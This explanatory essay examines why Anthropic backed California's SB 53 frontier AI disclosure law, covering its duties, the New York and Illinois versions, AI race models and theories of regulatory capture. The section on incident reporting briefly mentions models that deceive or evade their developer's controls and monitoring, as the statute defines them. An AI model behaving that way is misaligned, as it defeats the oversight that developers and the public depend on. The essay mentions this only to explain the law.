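# Why some AI developers support frontier AI disclosure laws: public interest, rivals' costs and regulatory capture

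## What the state disclosure laws require and how developers divided over them

Frontier AI disclosure laws are state laws that require developers of the AI models that need the most computing power to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The first was California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with largely the same definitions and duties.

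Shortly before the final votes on California's SB 53, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to the legislature in support of the bill. SB 53 would bind Anthropic, and its heaviest duties would fall on companies of Anthropic's size. Firms more often lobby against such rules, and observers disagree about why Anthropic supported this one. Some accept the company's explanation that a common duty to disclose serves the public. Others suspect that Anthropic hoped to raise its rivals' costs, which means gaining from a rule because it burdens competitors more, or that it accepted a mild law to head off a stricter one. How plausible each explanation is depends a good deal on what the law requires and of whom.

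### Who SB 53 covers

A company's duties under SB 53 depend on how much computing power it has used in training and on its revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

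Revenue is an odd proxy for danger, and how it sorts companies bears on who gains from the law. A startup that has spent billions of its investors' dollars on training but sells little stays in the lighter tier, while a small AI laboratory inside a large conglomerate moves into the heavier one as soon as it trains a frontier model.

Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The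 definition excludes biased decisions, privacy breaches, lost jobs and any fall in the value of a company's shares.

### What developers must do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a company below the revenue threshold, the report need only give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

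Frontier developers of both sizes must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

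Two prohibitions also apply to all frontier developers. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. They also may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who sues need only show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Contractors are not protected, which leaves out many of the outside testers whom developers hire to attack their models before release.

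A large frontier developer has all of these duties and several more. It must write and publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute) that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

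Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results in their transparency reports, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that already publishes a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can include this information there. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns, update whoever raised a concern every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

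SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the final bill. It sets no safety standard, so a company could set its thresholds high and its safeguards low and still comply, provided it disclosed this and did what it said. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, which makes a voluntary policy enforceable. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years.

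Under SB 53, large frontier developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

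### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. His SB 1047 of 2024 would have required shutdown mechanisms and safety protocols before training, annual or periodic outside audits, and a new state oversight board, and it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended published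 risk assessments, incident reporting and wider whistleblower protection, an approach that supporters of SB 53 called "trust but verify". Within weeks, Wiener added transparency duties along these lines to SB 53, which he had introduced earlier with a smaller scope (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

Amendments of 5 September 2025 weakened the bill's verification provisions before it passed. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered. The state's Department of Technology now makes yearly recommendations on the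 definitions, which the legislature does not have to adopt. The Assembly committee said the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law initially differed more from California's than it does now. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned certain risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it be amended. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York into line with California. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* reports that the thresholds now match those in SB 53, but that developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53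 allows. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

Illinois went further with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, adopts the 72-hour deadline and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It passed the state House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework under Illinois law and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see unredacted documents,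 and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit. The auditor examines whether the company has met the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and how sound its internal controls are. But the Act leaves the company to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

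### Who supported and who opposed SB 53

The legislature's papers give the clearest dated record of positions on SB 53. Anthropic is missing from the list that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified on 9 September 2025, but it appears in the one the Assembly committee published for its hearing two days later. Anthropic therefore registered its support after the amendments of 5 September, though this does not show what it thought of the stricter earlier draft.

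| Position on SB 53 | Organisation | Date of record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Anthropic | 11 September 2025 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| Supported, as sponsors | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | 9 September 2025 | California Office of Senate Floor Analyses |
| Opposed | Business Software Alliance, Consumer Technology Association, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | 9 September 2025 | California Office of Senate Floor Analyses |
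| Opposed | Chamber of Progress | 11 September 2025 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| Opposed unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Insights Association, TechNet | 11 September 2025 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| On neither side of the list; position unclear | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 11 September 2025 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |

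Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register on either side. The rest of the support came mainly from AI safety organisations, trade unions, children's advocates and other civil society groups, along with a few small technology firms such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant and had no prospect of falling under the law soon. The organised opposition came from business and technology associations. The lists do not record neutral positions, and a company can lobby through an association or speak privately to a governor's office, so the absence of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft from them is weak evidence that those companies were indifferent.

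Some entries may also have been out of date. The committee warned that organisations might not have had time to revise their positions after the amendments. Four groups that the Senate's analysts listed simply as opposed appear in the Assembly's paper as opposed unless amended. Three of them, the state Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote a joint letter thanking Wiener for the changes and setting out their remaining objections.

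The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September. The Senate had approved an early version by 37 to 0 in May, and it accepted the final text by 29 to 8 the day after the Assembly vote, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records. Anthropic's support was qualified. In its letter, it described federal rules as the ideal and state laws as a patchwork, and asked California to act because the federal government had not.

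## The public-interest case: a common duty to disclose

Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the amendments that weakened the bill. Anthropic (2025) argued that leading developers already did much of what the bill required, that competition could push them to do less of it, and that a duty on all of them would remove that pressure. If this is right, a developer can want a law that binds it without wanting to harm its rivals, and the public benefits from the same law.

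### Anthropic's argument and what else it asked for

According to Anthropic, the bill would make existing practices mandatory. Anthropic already published system cards and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models become more capable. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches while competing hard with one another.

Anthropic argued for a law requiring what companies already do because developers of increasingly powerful models might otherwise come under pressure to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" in order to compete. With a common duty, they could still compete over everything else. Anthropic called this a level playing field, since no company would be at a disadvantage for meeting a duty that its competitors shared. It expected the pressure to grow, and it named no company that had already cut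 back its programs.

Anthropic also preferred this bill to SB 1047, which it thought was weakened by prescriptive technical mandates. It approved of the bill's lighter treatment of startups because it considered them less likely to build powerful models and thought they should not carry needless burdens.

Anthropic then listed three changes it hoped would follow. It accepted the computing threshold of 10^26 operations as a start, but said some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed, although the amendments of 5 September had just taken away the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered. The list did not include the independent audits that the same amendments had removed. Such a list is easy to write, so it is only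 slight evidence of motive, but it does show where Anthropic thought a disclosure law might fail.

### A disclosure game for two firms

The argument is easier to check as a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to publish their safety test results. Publishing takes staff time, gives critics material to use against the developer and gives rivals hints about its work, but both developers benefit when the public has reason to trust the industry. Suppose that each gets 3 if both disclose and 2 if neither does. If only one discloses, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. The table shows one firm's payoffs.

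| Firm's choice | Rival discloses | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 3 | 1 |
| Withhold, no law | 4 | 2 |
| Withhold, penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a law, each firm does better by withholding, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival discloses and 2 rather than 1 if its rival withholds. Both firms therefore withhold and get 2 each, although both would prefer that both disclose. With a penalty of 2 for withholding, each firm does better by disclosing, since it gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival discloses and 1 rather than 0 if its rival withholds. Both firms then disclose and get 3 each, so each gains 1 from a law that it must obey, and neither pays the penalty. A selfish firm would lobby for this law, provided that complying lowered its payoff by less than 1.

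The penalty has to be larger than the advantage from withholding, which is 1 in both columns. With a fine of 0.5, both firms would still withhold, and each would be 0.5 worse off.

The law would serve a different purpose if a firm that withholds alone got 2.5 instead of 4. A firm that expects its rival to disclose would then disclose too, because 3 is more than 2.5, while a firm that expects its rival to withhold would still withhold. Mutual disclosure and mutual withholding could therefore both last. The firms would need confidence in each other more than they would need a threat, and a believable promise might work as well as a statute.

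This second version fits Anthropic's announcement better. If the payoff for withholding had been 4 in September 2025, no selfish firm would have been disclosing, yet by Anthropic's account at least four large developers were. Either they had reasons to disclose that the payoffs leave out, or the payoff for withholding was still modest. Anthropic's claims that companies already disclose and that they might stop are consistent if that payoff is rising as the commercial stakes grow.

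Such a game can show that a rule makes both firms better off, and so that they may sincerely want it, but not that the public should want it too. Two companies that fix prices escape a dilemma of exactly the same form, and their customers pay for it. The public-interest case also depends on showing that the competition the rule restrains was harming the public.

### Economic models of the race

Economists have modelled that harm for about a decade, though mostly as a race to build or release AI systems at the expense of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which safety precautions slow a developer down and the fastest developer wins. Each developer skimps on safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to skimp too.

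*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the risk of catastrophe. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe on reaching AGI goes up.

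In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected payoff for the firms only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number the expected payoff is negative, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

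Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the school that firms' calls for regulation need not be read only as public-minded restraint, because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety" to keep up with rivals. The logic is the same as in the disclosure game, with safety spending in place of disclosure. The paper adds that a single firm can sometimes improve matters alone. If it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and everyone may end up better off. A published framework that a court can enforce might serve as such a commitment, although SB 53 lets the company rewrite its framework.

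In this model, having fewer firms can make the race safer, and consolidation is among the policies that can improve welfare. A large developer could therefore argue that a rule that drove out its smaller rivals served the public interest, but the rule would also raise its profits, making it harder for the developer to appear disinterested.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in the Toulouse School of Economics paper *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a more qualified answer about competition. In their two-period model, each of two firms can release its AI system in the first period, or test it then and release it in the second. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, and its firm pays for only part of the damage. If only one firm releases in the first period and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows. Because developers build on similar models,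 the two systems are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe.

The paper gives an exact solution for the case of perfect testing, and the table applies its formulas to illustrative numbers. Each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the firm's liability is five times a monopolist's profit for one period, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and the second period counts as much as the first. Payoffs are in units of that monopoly profit.

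| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | Both rush | Rush alone | Wait alone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.15 | Both rush |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Both rush or both wait |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | Both wait |

With a share of 90 per cent, the payoffs have the same order as in the first disclosure game, and both firms release untested systems although both would prefer to wait. At 70 per cent, each firm rushes only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. At 60 per cent, there is no race. Competition therefore causes a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early although they would jointly earn more by waiting, only if the advantage of being first is large. Choi and colleagues also find that a race is more likely when the firms' systems are similar. When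 testing is imprecise, each firm may instead hold back so that its rival will go first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

Choi and colleagues also address the price-fixing problem by comparing the firms' joint interest with society's. The two match when the ratio of the harm a firm does not pay for to the harm it is liable for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, for example, the firm should be liable for half the total damage. Even with correct liability, each firm would still want to get ahead of the other. Where policymakers cannot reduce the advantage of getting ahead, Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk assessment may be justified, citing the EU's AI Act. This supports rules against premature release, but it supports a duty to publish only so far as publishing makes premature release less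 attractive.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more sceptical of rules that leave developers free to set their own pace. In his model, three AI laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In his main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research spending would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut it only to about 54 per cent.

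The numbers describe a scenario that Gan took largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he does not offer them as estimates. He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and concludes that it would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up. The same reasoning applies to SB 53, which does not limit speed either. A company that wants the whole industry to slow down therefore has little reason to expect this law to do it, so the public-interest case for SB 53 has to rest on the value of disclosure itself.

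Disclosure could still help developers restrain one another by letting them see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

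In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms push a technology forward, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends within a calculable limit. If they find out slowly enough, a firm gains little by stopping first, and both may race until disaster is certain. Learning sooner is not always better, because it also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. SB 53 gives rivals only a partial view of each other, because developers send their summaries of risks from internal use to the state in confidence.

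### Why a law might be unnecessary, and why it might not

Economic theory also suggests that good developers would publish without being required to. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their products will tend to do so voluntarily, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose developers' safety practices score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and customers can check any score that a developer publishes. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer is average and treat it as a 50. Developers above 50 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers score below 50 and treat them as 25s, so developers between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. On this theory, SB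 53 would require developers to disclose information that they would soon have published anyway.

Unravelling requires publication to have no drawbacks, but publishing the details of safety tests can reveal trade secrets, expose weaknesses to attackers and create evidence for lawsuits. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points, a developer that scores 20 is left with 10, which is also what customers assume about a silent developer when everyone below 20 is silent. Developers that score under 20 therefore don't publish. If the drawbacks are equivalent to 30 points, developers under 60 don't publish, and at 50 points or more nobody does.

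Customers must also know that a silent developer has a score it is withholding. Suppose that half of all developers have never tested their models properly and have no score to publish. A developer with a bad score can then pass for one that has not tested. If publishing costs nothing in the same example, customers treat a silent developer as if it had scored 41, and every developer that knows its score is lower stays silent. Testing for catastrophic risk is new and has few agreed measures, so a customer would struggle to tell whether a developer had no results or bad ones.

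For the risks that SB 53 covers, the more serious failure is that customers may not care enough about safety. A company that buys a coding assistant wants it to write good code. If the same model helped someone make a biological weapon, nearly all of the harm would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers have little reason to pay more to reduce that risk, so a developer earns little by proving that its model is safer. Without pressure from customers, unravelling may never start.

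Developers may also publish too little because their rivals can learn from what they publish. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm keeps its test results private, while everyone sees what happens after release. When two systems share the same risks, one developer's discovery of a dangerous flaw helps the other, but the discoverer is not paid for it. If both had to publish, each could learn from the other. The effect on a race between developers is harder to predict. Choi and colleagues cite work by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti on firms competing to invest first in a risky project, where disclosure can either reduce premature investment or increase it.

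A developer with better practices stands to gain from the law for a different reason. Suppose it has published a score of 80, while a rival has scored 20 and kept the result private. In the example where half of developers have no results, customers treat the silent rival as if it had scored 41, so the better developer leads by 39 points. When the law makes the rival publish, the lead grows to 60. The better developer gains privately because the rival loses business once customers learn something true about it, which also benefits the customers, rather than because the rival's costs rise.

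Anthropic may not gain much in this way, for the same reason that voluntary disclosure is likely to fall short. If customers care little about catastrophic risk, a rival's poor score will influence few of them. The gain would have to come from other readers of such reports, perhaps regulators, investors or researchers choosing where to work. It would also depend on Anthropic's practices being better than its rivals', which outsiders could judge more easily if a law required all developers to publish.

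### Whether the pressure is real and the law reaches it

The public-interest explanation can hold even if Anthropic supported SB 53 for its own benefit. In the disclosure game, each firm supports the law because it gains 1, and that gain comes from the same change that gives the public its information. The explanation is doubtful if firms faced little pressure to disclose less, or if the law leaves out the companies that create that pressure.

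The models are little help in judging whether the pressure exists, because it is one of their assumptions. Gan assumed that laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition in his model to produce that figure. When he tried periods shorter than about 13 months, or a risk of catastrophe below about 12 per cent at full speed, no strength of competition produced it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable. These are reasonable assumptions, and the remarks by Hassabis and Amodei suggest that people who run AI companies feel something like the pressure. But they were talking about how fast to build AI, and a company can build faster without publishing less.

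On disclosure, the evidence in Anthropic's announcement counts against its prediction, because the companies it named had kept publishing while they competed. But some disclosures that a safety-minded company might make were not yet common practice. A year later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. That shows a gap in voluntary disclosure, but not a cutback under pressure, because OpenAI had not yet adopted the practice. A record of developers publishing less as competition intensified would better support Anthropic's prediction.

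Whether the law covers the right companies depends partly on which company determines how much risk the others take. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that all competitors end up taking the same level of risk, and that the most reckless one determines which levels can last. In that model, extra competitors make the race less reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later paper Polborn co-wrote, finds the opposite, so economists have not settled how the number of firms matters. If Polborn's earlier model is right, a law that exempts the most reckless developer does little to reduce the risks the others take. Anthropic defends SB 53's lighter tier on the grounds that small companies are unlikely to build the most powerful models. That argument is fair for most startups but weak for a well-funded laboratory that has little revenue so far.

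In Gan's model, when one laboratory restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit that a rule on everyone would bring. This supports passing a law rather than relying on a voluntary pledge, and equally supports leaving no gaps in that law.

SB 53's penalties may be too small to deter even the companies it covers in full. The penalty in the game works because it is larger than the gain from withholding. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a large developer could expect to gain more than that by not disclosing a problem that might delay a major release. The law would then deter it only if the fines for many violations added up, or if the Attorney General's lawsuit did more damage than the fine.

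The game also leaves out a company's option to obey the law with a framework so general that it reveals nothing. If candour puts developers at a competitive disadvantage, they may publish vaguer documents, and a common duty like the one in SB 53 would not prevent this. Anthropic asked for more detail on tests and safeguards to address this weakness, but the legislature passed the bill without that change.

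## The self-interest case: raising rivals' costs and alliances with safety advocates

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself rather than the public. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), he was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, who had described AI as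 a "real and mysterious creature".

The accusation assumes that a company can profit from a law it must itself obey. Economists worked out long ago when this can happen, and their conditions are specific enough to compare with SB 53.

### How a rule can raise profits as well as costs

A firm that uses predatory pricing sells at a loss until its rivals close, then tries to win the money back. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, by Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), describes how a firm can avoid this loss by raising its competitors' costs instead. Rivals with higher costs soon cut their output, so the firm can raise its price or sell more straight away, and it gains even if they stay in business. The paper's examples of ways to raise rivals' costs include exclusive contracts, industry-wide wage agreements and government regulation.

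Their model has one large firm, which sets the market price, and many small firms, which take that price as given. The large firm gains from a rule if, at its existing output, the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose the large firm sells 1,000 units at 100 each with an average cost of 80, for a profit of 20,000. If a rule raises the price to 106 and the firm's average cost to 82, the firm earns 24 per unit, or 24,000. If the rule raises its average cost to 82 but the price stays at 100, the firm earns 18,000.

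Whether the price moves depends on the small firms and the buyers. Suppose the small firms together also sell 1,000 units, and the rule adds 12 to the cost of each unit they make but only 2 to the large firm's. The small firms cannot pass on the whole 12, because some buyers would go without. While the large firm's output stays the same, the model gives

price rise = rise in rivals' cost per extra unit ÷ (1 + d ÷ (r × s))

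where d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, s is the percentage by which small firms expand their output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and r is the small firms' share of the market. With d at 1, s at 2 and r at one half, the price rises by 12 ÷ 2, or 6, which is the 106 in the example. The small firms then sell 880 units at a thinner margin, and buyers pay more for less.

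If buyers leave more readily, with d at 5, the price rises by only 12 ÷ 6, or 2. The rule also costs the large firm 2, so the firm gains nothing, and with any higher d it loses. An AI developer hoping to profit this way would therefore have to worry about customers switching to models the rule does not cover.

The rule must also raise the cost of each extra unit rivals make by more than it raises the large firm's average cost. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. This happens most easily when the standard describes what the dominant firm already does.

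### Why a fixed cost works differently

Complying with SB 53 is a fixed cost, because writing a safety framework or reporting an incident costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or ten million. A firm chooses how much to sell by comparing what one more unit earns with what it costs, and a fixed cost doesn't change that comparison. The firm therefore sells the same amount at the same price and makes less profit. In the example, a yearly compliance cost of 2,000 would leave the price at 100 and cut the large firm's profit to 18,000. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output.

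A fixed cost raises the price only if it makes rivals leave the market or stay out of it. Suppose every small firm must also pay 2,000 a year, and those that earn less than that close. If the firms that close had supplied 8 per cent of the small firms' output, the price would rise to about 102, just enough to cover the large firm's own bill. If they had supplied 20 per cent, the price would rise to about 105.60, and the large firm would earn about 23,600.

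The large firm can also gain even if no competitor closes. Suppose newcomers were about to enter and push the price down to 95, which would have cut its profit to 15,000. If the bill keeps them out, the large firm earns 18,000. That is less than the 20,000 it earned before, so the rule seems to have hurt it, but it is 3,000 better off than it would have been without the bill. Such a gain is hard to detect because there is no record of the companies that never started.

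SB 53 is poorly suited to either purpose. Such a strategy would need to drive out the smaller frontier developers, but they have lighter duties under the law. The companies with the full set of duties include Anthropic's biggest rivals, and a fixed cost is a smaller share of sales for Google or Microsoft than for Anthropic.

That leaves companies that have not yet trained a frontier model and might decide not to. In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve as developers spend more on computing power, not because of regulation. If he is right, the price of chips already keeps most newcomers out, and the added cost of disclosure, if small, will change few companies' decisions.

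### What industries want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Control over who may enter a market is central to his theory. He allowed for exceptions that burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. The article has become the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it. Sacks cited Stigler in August 2026, according to the Japanese news digest TechFeed.

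Oil import quotas cost the United States at least $5 billion a year, and Stigler asked why the industry did not request cash instead, since $2.5 billion would have satisfied it equally well. His answer was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. He therefore expected that any industry with enough political power would seek control over entry. For example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He thought industries also sought subsidies, help against substitute products and legal price-fixing.

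He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected strict limits where railways had most to lose, and looser ones where farmers, a powerful lobby, owned many trucks. The limits followed this pattern. Together with road quality, these two factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

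The correlation shows that the limits suited the railways and the farmers, but not that either group obtained them. An essay in ProMarket, the publication of a research centre at Chicago named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. The essay's chief example is the article's best-known sentence, about industries acquiring regulation.

SB 53 gives Anthropic none of Stigler's four benefits directly. It pays developers nothing, sets no prices and suppresses no substitutes, and any company may still train and release a model. The lighter requirements for smaller developers fit another part of his article, where he explained why industries rarely get everything they want. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of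 their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. If small developers had similar influence in California, that reduced what a large developer could hope to gain from the law.

Stigler also expected regulation to slow the growth of new firms. SB 53 adds duties when a frontier developer's revenue passes $500 million, but few companies that large are vulnerable newcomers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

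Bruce Yandle explained why harmful rules can attract public support. In 1976 he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew a good deal of it, and that some people in the affected industries feared he would succeed in getting rid of the costly rules.

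Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its name from two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close for the day. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such coalitions did best where there was a real public concern and the remedy also moved money from one group to another.

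The comparison fits SB 53 imperfectly. The civil society groups that sponsored the bill fit the role of the Baptists, but a bootlegger profits because he does not obey the law that closes the bars. Anthropic must obey SB 53, so it resembles a bar owner who campaigns for Sunday closing. He might do so to stop competitors from forcing him to open on Sundays, which is the level-playing-field argument again, or because he expects smaller bars to go out of business. The second reason applies only if the law hurts the others more than it hurts him.

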